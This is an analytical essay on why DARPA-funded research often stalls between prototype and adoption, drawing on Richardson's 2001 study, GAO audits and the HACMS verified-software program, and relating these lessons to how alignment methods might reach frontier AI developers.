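# Technology transition and the valley of death in ARPA-funded research, and what they imply for alignment methods

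## How an ARPA hands over its results, and where the handover fails

Technology transition is the handover of a research result to an organization that develops it further or uses it. The term is most common in defense, where the office that pays for an invention is seldom the office that buys the finished equipment. The handover is hardest for agencies like the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They pay outside teams to attempt risky projects for a few years and then move on, and many projects end with a working prototype that nobody takes up. The valley of death is the usual name for the period after the research funder stops paying and before an adopter starts.

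Governments now also pay for research on alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. Some of that money goes through DARPA-like agencies, while a few companies train the most capable models. Whether alignment methods will also stall at the handover depends on what causes research to stall there, and defense has the longest record to learn from.

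### The ARPA model

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, wanted an agency for important work that fell under no one's mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), DARPA spent about $3 billion a year with little more than 200 government employees, almost 100 of them program managers. A program manager designs a program, chooses its projects, sets milestones, and can end a project that misses them. Managers need the agreement of the agency's leaders, but peer review is optional. They usually stay three to five years. DARPA generally funds an idea only until it knows whether the idea is feasible, which also takes three to five years. The agency runs no laboratories and contracts out its research. In fiscal year 2017, companies did nearly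 70 percent of it and universities 15 percent. The United States later copied the model for energy research in ARPA-E, and Britain did so in its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

This arrangement lets the agency start and stop things quickly, but it also leaves DARPA with little use of its own for a finished prototype, since it has no factory, product line or troops. The manager who knows the prototype best may leave at about the time it is ready. Richardson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a Potomac Institute study that DARPA paid for, found that the agency had few effective ways to keep marketing a product after its program ended. DARPA also works outside the formal military requirements, which are the detailed specifications a new weapon must meet before a service can buy it, so a prototype often fits no planned purchase. McElroy's purpose makes this likely from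 the start, because nobody is waiting for the result of work that fits nobody's mission.

### From idea to purchase

Suppose DARPA wants a portable radio that keeps working under heavy jamming. Engineers would track its progress by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale of maturity that the Pentagon adopted from NASA.

| TRL | What the level means | The imaginary radio | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
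| 1 | Researchers observe and report basic principles | A university group shows that a receiver could pick a signal out of jamming | A basic-research funder |
| 2 | They formulate a concept or application | A program manager outlines a portable radio | DARPA |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments confirm the critical function | A contractor's circuit recovers a jammed signal on the bench | DARPA |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | A rack of equipment sends and receives indoors | DARPA |
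| 5 | Components work together in a relevant environment | The rack holds a link outdoors against a real jammer | DARPA |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A backpack version passes a trial on a test range | DARPA, in the program's last year |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Soldiers carry it through an exercise with their own vehicles and batteries | The Army's buyers, if they have a program for it; otherwise nobody |
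| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The production model passes the Army's tests | The Army |
| 9 | The system works in real missions | Units use it on deployment | The Army |

The break after level 6 follows from how the Pentagon divides its budget. Codes 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 cover basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, and nearly all of DARPA's money falls under them. Code 6.4 covers advanced components and prototypes, including tests in realistic conditions. Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that either the researchers or the buyers could do this work. The buyers traditionally do it, according to GAO's *Best Practices* (2006). They also had more to spend, with about $58 billion for product development in fiscal year 2006, compared with about $13 billion on the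 research side.

So there is money for the radio's Army exercise, but it belongs to people who have not yet decided that they want the radio. To spend it, they would normally need a program of record, which is a purchase program with approved requirements and its own budget line. They could hardly have planned one for a radio that did not exist. Richardson observed that needing the money immediately is often a bigger obstacle than the amount, because the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system is rigid. While the Army works out its next budget, the contractor moves its engineers to funded jobs and the program manager's term ends, though nobody has judged the radio to be bad.

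The missing stage can also cost more than the invention. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over more than fifteen years on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors need. By Richardson's account, only 10 to 20 percent of that went to early development, and the rest went to testing whether the material would fit and function in particular military applications. DARPA funded both stages itself, over several times the length of a normal program.

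A program manager can also bring in a likely user before the money runs out. DARPA did this with RadioMap, a program meant to help the military use the radio spectrum more efficiently. Defense One reported in *GAO* (2015) that the Marine Corps was helping to test the system as it entered its third phase, and that DARPA hoped to see it in live use in 2017.

### Why neither side pays

Industry coined the nickname "valley of death," according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. Companies had reason to name the problem, since they build the prototypes and are left with them when the handover fails. In 2011, at Congress's direction, the Pentagon started a Rapid Innovation Program to help move such technologies into major weapon programs, and companies submitted more than 11,000 short proposals.

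GAO's auditors attribute the gap to buyers wanting more mature technology than research funders will pay for. In the 2006 audit, the research side said its goal was to demonstrate a technology in a relevant environment, which is level 5 or 6. The auditors also visited Boeing, IBM, Motorola and 3M to see how companies manage the handover. Corporate laboratories there keep developing a technology until a prototype works in an operational environment, which is level 7, and head office pays for most of that work. The product line acts as a customer until its managers trust the technology, and then gradually takes over the cost. Motorola and 3M also require a product line to commit to a project before it nears the end of its development stage. Without that commitment, the project stops or has to prove its worth another way. A product line may still refuse the technology, and officials at 3M named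 costly manufacturing as a major reason.

Many of DARPA's customers told Richardson's team that the agency tends to quit too early, well before a technology is ready to go into a military system.

Data on cost overruns give some support to their caution. Among 52 major weapon programs that GAO reviewed, those that began with mature technologies exceeded their first full estimate of development cost by an average of 4.8 percent, while those that began with immature technologies exceeded it by about 35 percent. The comparison is less reliable than these figures suggest, because 90 percent of the programs started with immature technologies, which leaves only about five in the other group, and because ambitious weapons probably tend both to need newer technology and to cost more than planned. Individual programs show the same pattern. The cost of each F/A-22 fighter, for example, grew by 189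 percent, in large part because of unfinished technology, and the Air Force cut its order from 648 aircraft to 183.

The same figures show that buyers often take immature technology when they want it badly enough. In 2006 GAO complained that they took it too early and then had to finish the research inside an expensive purchase program. So when the work at levels 6 and 7 is missing, some prototypes never find a buyer, and others go into weapons before they are ready. The second problem persists. In July 2026, GAO's yearly review of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs reported that some programs on a faster purchasing route had begun with immature technologies and that this hindered timely transition.

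In 2006 GAO proposed setting aside part of the 6.4 money for the researchers, so that they could carry a technology to the point of handover. The Pentagon refused, saying the research side should not have additional resources for that purpose. The argument over who controls the money continued in February 2026, when GAO asked Congress to consider giving the Pentagon's central research office the authority to certify budgets. The military services replied that further limits of this kind would restrict their autonomy "to an unacceptable degree", according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *GAO*.

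At Motorola or 3M, a head office oversees both the laboratory and the product line, so it can settle such a dispute. The Pentagon has sometimes done the same, as it did with stealth aircraft. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (2019), two companies had credible designs by 1975 for a plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA's staff wanted to build one and fly it, but the agency's director, George Heilmeier, refused to go ahead without Air Force backing. The Air Force doubted that a plane with such compromised performance would be worth having, and it was busy with the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, took the matter to the Air Force chief of staff, and they agreed that the Air Force would actively support the prototype, provided that the money did not come out of its existing programs. DARPA began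 the prototype in 1976 and went on supporting the Air Force's work until 1981, and the F-117A attack aircraft followed.

Heilmeier also left DARPA a list of questions that program managers still use to win approval for a program. The questions cover the program's aims, novelty, risks, cost and duration, who would care if it succeeded, and how to test for success. The list doesn't cover who will pay after DARPA stops, though his own handling of the stealth aircraft depended on that.

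### Three routes out of DARPA

Richardson's team took about fifty products that DARPA had passed to the military in the 1990s and sorted them by the organization that paid next.

About 60 percent went straight to a military buyer. A service's purchasing office took over the funding, and the company that had built the prototype for DARPA did much of the selling but put in little or no money of its own. Another 30 percent went through a company that spent substantial funds of its own on the product and then sold it to the military. These were mostly smaller programs, and the products often had a civilian market too. The remaining 10 percent went through a military laboratory, which developed the technology further on its own research budget before a purchasing office took it over.

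A program manager cannot tell from these shares which route is most likely to work, because the team collected only successes. The same limit applies to the study's finding that nearly 90 percent of the products had reached maturity level 6 or higher when they left DARPA, since the failures may have been just as mature. Among the successes, the route through industry looks strong. Its products were more mature than the others when they left DARPA and had the highest average impact, on a scale that the researchers themselves called subjective. Products that went through a military laboratory had the lowest average impact.

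Even on the direct route, the buyer could resist. The Javelin anti-tank missile grew out of a DARPA concept called Tank Breaker, and the Army's missile command preferred a rival design until a competitive shoot-off vindicated DARPA and its contractors. The M-16 rifle met firmer resistance. In the early 1960s the Army's chief of staff rejected its forerunner, the AR-15, in favor of a heavier weapon. DARPA bought 1,000 AR-15s for trials in Vietnam, at a cost of about $500,000. In 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, stopped production of the heavier rifle and spent the money on AR-15s. By Richardson's figures, the DARPA program probably cost less than $1 million, and the military later bought $2 to $3 billion worth of rifles. The AR-15 was already mature enough to use, but the Army preferred a different rifle and McNamara had to overrule it.

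### What counts as a transition

The Pentagon has no standard definition of technology transition, so DARPA can choose its own. The agency's practice, and the study it commissioned, have given credit for at least these outcomes:

- a military service fields the result, either as a complete system or as a part of one;
- a major weapon program that is still in development adopts it;
- another organization takes it on for follow-on development;
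- a company turns it into a commercial product.

The third outcome is the loosest use of the word "transition". *Watchdog* (Nextgov, 2015) gives the example of a DARPA project to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had moved into follow-on development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended.

The transition rate can depend heavily on what counts as a transition. Suppose ten programs finish. Two of the results reach troops, one enters a weapon program, three go to laboratories for more work, one becomes a commercial product and three are not used further. The transition rate is 20 percent if only use by troops counts, 30 percent if entering a weapon program also counts, and 70 percent if further laboratory work and commercial products count too. To calculate any of these rates, someone has to track what happens to projects after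 they end. In March 2013 GAO identified 20 Pentagon programs meant to help technologies cross the valley of death, and recommended that the Pentagon require them to track and measure the outcomes of their projects.

DARPA has a fair argument for counting transitions generously. A long-term technology usually passes through many hands before it reaches a fielded system, and Richardson found that it often loses its connection with DARPA on the way, so a strict early count will miss real successes. But the loose definition has made the agency hard to audit. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) treats transition as the movement of technology to military users, including purchase programs. GAO could not give a reliable transition rate for the 150 programs DARPA had completed in the previous five years because the agency's definitions and assessments were too inconsistent. It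 also concluded that DARPA treats transition as secondary to inventing radically new technology.

### Who is supposed to adopt

Despite this friction, DARPA has an advantage over its imitators because its main customers belong to the same department and answer to the same secretary, who can overrule them, as McNamara did.

ARPA-E has no such customer. The Department of Energy does not buy power plants or car batteries the way the Army buys radios, so ARPA-E's results have to reach private markets. Congress allowed for this in law. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* describes how each project team writes a plan for taking its technology to market, the agency employs advisers to help with it, and program directors look for commercial partners. The same law requires ARPA-E to work in areas that industry is unlikely to enter by itself, so the agency must later win over the companies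 that held back at the start. Still, a market has many buyers and investors, and a battery company that fails with one can try the next.

A public funder of alignment research has neither a customer in its own department nor a wide market. If a method is meant for the most capable AI systems, only the few frontier developers that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could adopt it. They decide what goes into a model's training, how much access outside researchers have to its inner workings, when to release it, and with what safeguards. A university group can test a new training method on a small open model, much as a contractor can test a radio on a range. The equivalent of the Army exercise at level 7 is training a frontier model with the method, which only the developer can do.

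## How often DARPA results are adopted: 18 programs begun in 1991 and 10 audited in 2015

Calculating DARPA's transition rate requires a list of the programs it started, including unsuccessful ones, and a record of what became of each. DARPA had no such list, so Richardson's team made one for fiscal 1991 and found that 12 of the 18 programs had produced something used in military equipment or a major weapon program. In 2015, GAO's auditors concluded that DARPA's records could not support a reliable rate, so they examined ten finished programs to see what the successful ones had in common.

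### The programs of 1991

The team's list of fifty products from the 1990s included only successes. To include failures as well, the researchers traced the programs that DARPA began in a single year. They estimated that a technology takes five to twenty years to go from its start at DARPA to a fielded system, so most programs about ten years old would have finished. The team could also still reach many of the people who had run them.

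No document listed the programs begun in 1991, so the researchers pieced a list together from directors' statements, published calls for proposals and a printout of old budgets. They admit that they may have missed some. They deliberately excluded one program, a counter-drug effort that soon moved to the Justice Department. They then interviewed program managers and followed up with the contractors and military officials the managers named.

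Twelve of the 18 programs succeeded, or 67 percent, when the researchers had expected about 25 percent. Most of what the military adopted was modest in scale, such as armor tiles, ceramic bearings for submarine pumps, crystals for infrared sensors and software for scheduling airlifts. None of the twelve was a complete weapon or vehicle. The team rated the impact of eight as "significant", the lowest of its three grades, four as "very significant" and none as "disruptive".

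Richardson's team judged the figure against a 1997 survey of corporate product development by Stevens and Burley, who found that about 3,000 raw ideas yield one commercial success. The success rate rises as companies weed out ideas, to about 11 percent for projects that reach "significant development" and 25 percent for those that reach "major development". The team placed DARPA's programs between these stages and set the expected rate at 18 to 25 percent. It also used a 1996 projection that 33 percent of the projects in DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project, which paid companies to develop technology with both military and civilian uses, would transition.

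DARPA did very well by this measure, but a company's product has to sell, while a DARPA program counted as a success once the military had adopted any part of its output. One of the twelve successes, the advanced ceramics program, paid for 14 projects to fit ceramic parts into existing equipment. Three of them, or 21 percent, had reached the field when the team wrote, which is within the industry range. The team expected about half to get there eventually.

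### How far the rate depends on the list

Half of the 18 programs were set up in ways that made success more likely. Five were "insertion" programs, which DARPA created to get maturing technology into military equipment faster, and four of them succeeded. Four others were consortia, in which several companies or universities shared the cost of early research, and three of those succeeded. The team suggested that companies spending their own money may prefer less risky research. Without these nine programs, the success rate falls to 5 in 9, or 56 percent.

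Two of the successes were not really new in 1991. DARPA had asked for proposals on high-definition displays in 1989. SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to do the work of several separate radios, began at an Air Force laboratory, and DARPA took it over in 1993. The researchers noticed this problem with SPEAKeasy but kept the program in their study, partly because they had very good data about its transition. That is a sensible way to choose case studies, but it biases a success rate, because a program that never transitioned has no such data.

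One of the failures, on the other hand, might have counted as a success. It was a memory chip that Micron sold commercially but the military did not adopt, and DARPA has claimed credit for commercial products elsewhere.

| Programs counted | Transitioned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 18, with commercial sale as a success | 13 of 18 | 72% |
| All 18, as Richardson's team counted them | 12 of 18 | 67% |
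| Without the two that began in other years | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Without insertion programs and consortia | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Without any of these eleven programs | 3 of 7 | 43% |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the industry benchmark, but they come from few programs. If the 18 programs were a random sample of DARPA's work over many years, 12 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 41 to 87 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The sample was also far from random, because all 18 programs date from the end of the Cold War, when Congress had just given DARPA extra money for consortia.

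The number of successes found also depends on how hard the researchers looked. Only half of the 1991 successes were on the list of 1990s products that they had compiled earlier. They concluded that if 1991 was typical, DARPA has missed half of its successes. A determined search may also turn up a success for almost any program that produced working parts. A bearing or a laser passes through many companies on its way into an aircraft, and a researcher who follows enough of those paths will probably find a military user. DARPA paid for this search, and much of the evidence came from the managers who had run the programs, although several of them spoke frankly about failure.

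Some of the team's sums are wrong. Richardson gives 124 products over forty years as 1.6 a year, but the correct figure is 3.1. The impact ratings for the same products add up to 125. One passage lists ten successes from 1991, eight of them from small programs, but the program-by-program table has twelve, ten of them small, which supports the main figure of 12 in 18. The error in the yearly rate is more misleading because it appears next to a figure of about 5 products a year for the 1990s. The comparison makes DARPA's output seem to have tripled, but the 1990s were only about 60 percent above the forty-year average. The researchers also found far better records for recent years.

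Eleven of the twelve successes had reached at least readiness level 6, the prototype stage, when they left DARPA. The team did not rate the six failures, but the case studies suggest that at least two were also mature, since Micron had its memory chip on the market and another company could make its product cheaply.

### A laser and a diamond

That other product was a thin plate of artificial diamond. Its makers and DARPA planned to reach the military through the civilian market. The makers of a small laser in the same cohort had the same plan, but the two programs ended very differently.

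In the late 1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for optoelectronic devices, which convert electrical signals into light and back. DARPA put $5.7 million into a three-year consortium of General Electric, AT&T, IBM and Honeywell, which shared the cost. They wanted to replace the electrical links inside computers, which had become a bottleneck, with optical ones. Through the consortium, Honeywell developed a tiny, efficient laser called a VCSEL (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser), which it began to sell in 1996. Five years later Richardson's team estimated the market for the technology at $10 billion a year. By then Boeing had chosen the lasers for its 777 airliner and for the electronics of the Joint Strike Fighter.

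The program manager attributed much of the success to luck, because the technology was already on the verge of a breakthrough and a program that began one or two years earlier or later might have missed it. If that is right, the size of the market is weak evidence of how much DARPA's $5.7 million added. That money also followed earlier DARPA work on optical links, on which the agency has spent more than $100 million since the 1980s.

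The diamond program cost far more, about $68.6 million between 1991 and 1998. High-power electronics need a base that carries heat away from the chips, and diamond conducts heat more than five times as well as beryllium oxide, the usual material. But diamond was far too expensive, so DARPA hired Norton Diamond to find a cheaper way to make diamond plates. The price fell from $1,000 a carat to less than $1.

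Then DARPA and the military services tried to put the plates into real equipment. They found that most existing systems would need a complete redesign, costing many millions of dollars, to fix an overheating problem that the services did not consider critical. Only systems still being designed could take the new material, and those were years away. The civilian market was supposed to sustain the manufacturers, but it never developed for this use. Norton's new owner switched the plant to other products, and Europe, Japan and China took the lead in making diamond plates.

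Richardson's team thought that a little early attention to the equipment might have prevented the failure. It would at least have shown how long the manufacturers would have to wait for a military customer. The laser makers had customers outside the military about five years after their program began, so they could wait for the aircraft builders.

### The six that the military did not adopt

| Program | What happened |
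|---|---|
| Battlefield medicine | DARPA spent about $6 million on three small projects. The services said that if they wanted such research they would do it themselves. |
| Memory chips | Micron developed working chips and sold them to civilian customers. The program had no plan for reaching the military. |
| Diamond plates | The price fell by more than 99 percent, but existing equipment would have needed a redesign. |
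| Fuel cell for underwater vehicles | Loral's design never got past its first phase, and no DARPA vehicle was ready to receive it. DARPA spent about $14 million on it and as much on a rival design. |
| Measuring the brightness of ground-based lasers | Four national laboratories found that the measurement would work only in very favorable conditions. The Cold War ended, and DARPA stopped. |
| Vacuum electronics for radar | A Navy laboratory took over the research in the mid-1990s and was still working on it in 2001. |

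Only the memory chips and the diamond plates clearly match the usual picture of the valley of death, in which a working product has no military buyer. The fuel cell and the radar components were not ready for anyone to use. The laser study answered the question Congress had paid DARPA to look into, and the answer was discouraging. A low transition rate can therefore come from technical failure, which is normal in risky research. More money for the handover would not have rescued those programs.

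The radar program's manager had planned only to pass the work to a military laboratory. Richardson's team agreed that the program had met that goal, but would not count it until the technology reached the field.

The researchers noticed that three of the six had no clear objective, no written transition plan and little interest from the services. But missing plans are a weak explanation, because the diamond program failed despite having one. A consortium on superconducting electronics began without a transition plan because nobody knew yet what the material would be good for, and its components still reached military users about five years after the consortium ended. DARPA kept funding the field in the meantime.

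### Managers who leave before the handover

The SPEAKeasy radio counts as a success, but it nearly failed when DARPA changed directors. The Air Force had asked DARPA to take it on, and DARPA planned five years of work. A test version did very well in a military exercise in 1996, letting troops on the ground talk to aircraft. The new director decided DARPA should leave the field, ordered an immediate handover and took back the last thirty months of funding.

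The Army said it had no money for the radio in its budget plan. The Air Force said it wanted a product and had been offered only a technology. They agreed to continue the work at a low level. The program manager then happened to meet an official from the defense secretary's office at a retirement event and described SPEAKeasy. The official set up a working group, and in December 1997 the Pentagon's head of acquisition signed a plan that in effect required all the services to build future radios on SPEAKeasy's design. The Navy, which had paid nothing toward the research, was the first to buy.

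Managers leave far more often than directors do. Many of the managers Richardson's team interviewed said it could take up to a year to call for proposals, choose one and sign a contract. At the time, managers could stay for at most four years, which left about three for doing the research and finding a user. A new technology usually needs at least five years to reach the field, so most handovers fall to a successor, who may already have ten or fifteen projects to run.

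The successor also has less reason to care about the inherited program. Companies in the Technology Reinvestment Project often complained that "the new guy was more interested in his start-up program" than in helping them finish the old one. The manager of the infrared crystal program said that when an advocate leaves, the link to the military services weakens, and companies hesitate to invest their own money.

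An outsider can sometimes keep tracking a program's projects and pressing for their use after DARPA's funding ends. Larry Fehrenbacher, the technical adviser to the advanced ceramics program, offered to do this, but DARPA thought the job was done because the services were already testing the most promising parts. Several of those parts got no further than testing. The Navy dropped ceramic bearings for the Harrier jet after successful tests, and the Army found no opportunity to use ceramic diesel parts that had also passed.

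This is good evidence that turnover makes handovers harder, but it doesn't show how many handovers turnover prevents. DARPA's successes and failures both occurred under the same system of short terms. Measuring the effect would require comparing programs that changed managers with programs that didn't, which Richardson's team did not do. The team noticed that each of the four successful insertion programs had a champion, either the program manager or a contractor, while the diamond program had nobody to argue for it once DARPA stopped.

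DARPA has a good reason to keep terms short: it brings in people who know the newest research. Richardson recommended keeping the turnover but matching each manager's stay to the expected length of the projects, improving handovers between managers, and offering rewards for getting results into use.

### Lost records

Turnover also made it harder for the researchers to find out what had happened. The four national laboratories that studied laser brightness had written a final report, but the program manager no longer had a copy and the researchers could not find one through the Pentagon's technical archive. Congress had appropriated $10 million for that program, and ten years later the researchers could learn its outcome only from an interview.

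In 1985 Havelock and Bushnell, who studied how DARPA passes on its technology, found that the agency had no way to examine its own record, and they proposed a database of all its projects. In 1999 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, told DARPA to set up a process for learning from failed projects. Richardson repeated the advice in 2001.

Richardson's team half-seriously suggested that such figures had been neglected because Congress had misread them in the past and often expected more successes than history would support. A director who publishes a 25 percent success rate invites questions about the other 75 percent of the money. Without figures, each new manager starts without knowing what worked before, and nobody can tell whether a change in policy has helped.

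### The audit of 2015

GAO's auditors had the same problem with the 150 programs that DARPA completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Even a reliable rate for this group would not have been directly comparable to the 67 percent for 1991, because the 1991 group, unlike this one, included programs that DARPA abandoned halfway.

The auditors reviewed the documents of ten randomly chosen programs, which are too few to give a precise rate for the whole group.

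GAO used them to look for causes instead, and named four factors that contributed to success:

| Factor | When it could be seen |
|---|---|
| Military or commercial demand for the planned technology | Generally at the start |
| A link to a research area in which DARPA has sustained interest | Generally at the start |
| Collaboration with transition partners | Once the program was under way |
| Achievement of clearly defined technical goals | Once the program was under way |

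GAO ranked demand and sustained interest as the most important of the four factors. A funder can also see both before spending most of the money.

But ten cases are weak evidence about causes, because the auditors worked backward from finished programs and drew the factors from the same ten. In an invented example, five of ten programs succeed, and five of the ten share a trait unrelated to success. Of the 252 ways to choose which five succeed, 25 include exactly four programs with the trait, and one includes all five. The trait would therefore appear in at least four of the five successes about 10 percent of the time. An analyst who considers twenty such traits should expect about two to seem to explain success.

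Assessing the factors also takes judgment, and it is easier to say that a partner collaborated well, or that the goals were clear, once you know the partner adopted the result.

Cause and effect can also run the other way. An Army office that already intends to buy a device will send people to its trials, and DARPA has more reason to stay in a field where its programs are doing well. In both cases the auditors would find the factor in the successful programs, even if it had contributed little to their success.

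The 1991 programs offer a rough check, though again with hindsight. SPEAKeasy transitioned after DARPA had lost interest and while the Army and Air Force were hesitant. DARPA funded the diamond plates for seven years, but they failed for lack of demand. The armor tiles had the strongest demand. In the fall of 1990, before the Gulf War, the defense secretary asked DARPA for something to protect Marine Corps vehicles from Iraqi artillery. DARPA combined a ceramic material with a Velcro-like fastening, both of which it had already developed, and fitted 75 vehicles in less than 90 days for about $2 million.

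Collaboration seems to have helped HiPer-D, a program that tested networks of ordinary commercial computers for the Navy's Aegis combat system. DARPA's manager worked with the Navy and its main contractor. The Navy was already building the fifth version of Aegis and designing the sixth, so the team aimed for the seventh, which adopted its design. These few cases support demand and collaboration as explanations for adoption more than they support DARPA's own interest.

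A better test would score each program on the four factors at the start, then check later whether its results were adopted. GAO came close to recommending this when it called on DARPA to assess transition strategies at its regular milestone reviews, possibly using the four factors.

### Should DARPA aim for adoption?

According to GAO, DARPA's preference for radical invention affected how it ran its programs. It left transition to its program managers but gave them little training in it. Its leaders reviewed programs periodically but did not regularly look at how results would reach users. DARPA also mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's programs to help with transition, except for the small-business programs required by law. It said the requirements were hard to meet within the three to five years that a DARPA program typically lasts.

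The Defense Science Board made a serious case for these priorities in 1999. It thought DARPA had too many programs aimed at near-term demonstrations and too few with high risk and high payoff. It advised the agency not to require a military service's endorsement or money at the start, because high-risk programs seldom get either. Heilmeier, however, had refused to build the stealth aircraft until the Air Force supported it, so radical programs can get early backing. But the head of research above him was willing and able to obtain that support.

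The 1991 programs provide some support for the board's view. Their average impact was 1.33 on the three-point scale, compared with 1.52 for the products of the whole decade. Richardson's team suspected that DARPA had taken smaller risks that year, so the 67 percent rate may partly reflect caution. The manager of the display program recalled a director telling his staff that if they never failed, they "weren't walking close enough to the edge."

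Some programs also have aims that a transition count doesn't measure. DARPA's Robotics Challenge was a contest to build robots for disasters too dangerous for people. As Defense One reported, its main purpose was to advance robotics as a whole, so the Army might benefit later even if it got no robot from the contest.

These are good arguments for accepting a low transition rate, but much weaker ones for not knowing the rate. An agency that takes big risks still needs to find out which of its unused results were bad ideas and which were good ideas that nobody had the budget to buy.

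The Pentagon disputed that DARPA neglects transition. Stephen Welby, responding for the department, called it a "key focus" of the agency and objected that several findings "inaccurately characterize DARPA processes", according to Nextgov. He added that in 2013 the director had told the Adaptive Execution Office to help managers with transition.

GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon rejected the substance of each:

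- **Assess transition strategies at milestone reviews.** The Pentagon partly agreed at first, but in August 2016 it said that it would not order more assessment than DARPA already did. The director, it said, already discussed transition throughout a program's life.
- **Require more training in transition for program managers.** The Pentagon preferred DARPA's practice of fitting the training to each program, which it thought better suited to managers with short terms.
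- **Publish more technical data from finished programs.** The Pentagon refused from the start. It did not want to make DARPA use the Open Catalog, an experimental public collection of research results, or other government databases.

In June 2017 and again in June 2018, a DARPA representative told GAO that nothing had changed and that the agency planned no further action. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. By then, DARPA had moved its help for managers from the Adaptive Execution Office to a Warfighter Engagement Team that reports to the director and deputy director.

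## HACMS: software proved secure on a military helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran from about 2012 to 2017 and used mathematical proof to protect vehicles from hackers. It had three of the four factors that GAO linked to successful transition: clear technical goals, partners who built military vehicles, and DARPA's sustained interest in the field. The fourth factor, demand, was weak because military buyers did not require proofs with their software. The best-documented later use is of a component that predates the program. AI has now made proofs much cheaper to produce, so HACMS is also relevant to whether people will adopt research years later, once it costs less to apply.

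### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a tool writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The proof covers every input the specification describes, whereas testers can try only some inputs.

Suppose a program has to return the larger of two positive numbers. A careless specification might require only that the answer be at least as large as each of them. A program that adds the numbers would meet this specification, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification must also require that the answer be one of the two numbers.

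A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer and any unverified software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by DARPA's managers for the program, illustrates this with CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including a few in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. His team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and, in the verified part, found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler.

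### The seL4 kernel

The program's most important component was seL4, an operating-system kernel from an Australian research group. A kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices, so an attacker who takes control of it can usually reach everything else. The group proved that seL4's 10,000 lines of code behave as the specification requires. It then proved that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

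Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took another eleven, and the group spent nine more improving its proof tools, so the proof and tools together took ten times as much work as the kernel. The proof was about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code. The kernel was nearly as fast as an unverified competitor, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206.

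### Three rounds of attacks

HACMS had three 18-month phases. Its Air Team cost $18 million, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, an account by the seL4 group. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota analyzed the system's design, Galois wrote flight-control software, the seL4 group supplied the operating system, and Boeing provided a realistic aircraft. The seL4 group worked on four platforms, two of them aircraft, according to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong*.

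DARPA planned for transition by pairing an open experimental vehicle, which all the researchers could work on, with a restricted one. Engineers with access to the restricted vehicle then applied the same tools to it. The Air Team's pair was a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. Boeing was therefore both a participant in the program and a possible route to military customers.

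DARPA also hired professional hackers, called the Red Team, and gave them the source code and design documents. In the first round, they took over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. They also gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they chose. Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to hacking, according to DARPA's case study, *HACMS*.

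The team then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, much of it in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to prevent the memory errors that attackers often use to run their own code. The researchers also proved that the quadcopter would discard any command without valid credentials. The quadcopter lost some functions in the rewrite at first, and by the end of the first phase the team had restored only about 80 percent of its satellite navigation.

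Replacing everything on the helicopter was impractical, so Boeing's engineers ran its old mission software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. They split that software into separate compartments and rewrote the most critical parts. The camera software kept its old weaknesses but was isolated in its own compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, compares the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, and few of them were verification specialists.

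| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software on both aircraft | Source code and documents | They took control of both |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | The same, six weeks, and no physical access | They found no way in |
| Both aircraft after the second phase | The same, plus full control of the camera's compartment | They could disrupt the camera software but not the flight |
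| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | They compromised some subsystems, and the helicopter flew safely |

The second-phase result is the most informative because the attackers started inside the aircraft's computer and still could not get out of their compartment. A false camera signal could have been dangerous on its own, because the camera can lock on to a point on the ground and guide the helicopter into an orbit around it, as Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains. The mission software therefore checked what the camera sent, and in the third phase the team added a verified program that kept the helicopter inside a set area.

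These tests excluded radio jamming and attacks on the hardware. The proofs also covered much less than the whole aircraft. Ivory prevents memory errors, but a program written in it can still fly the aircraft incorrectly. The developers argued only informally that the kernel's proofs made the helicopter secure. In its case study, DARPA describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment, but this holds only if the proofs' assumptions, including those about the hardware, are correct.

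In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they failed.

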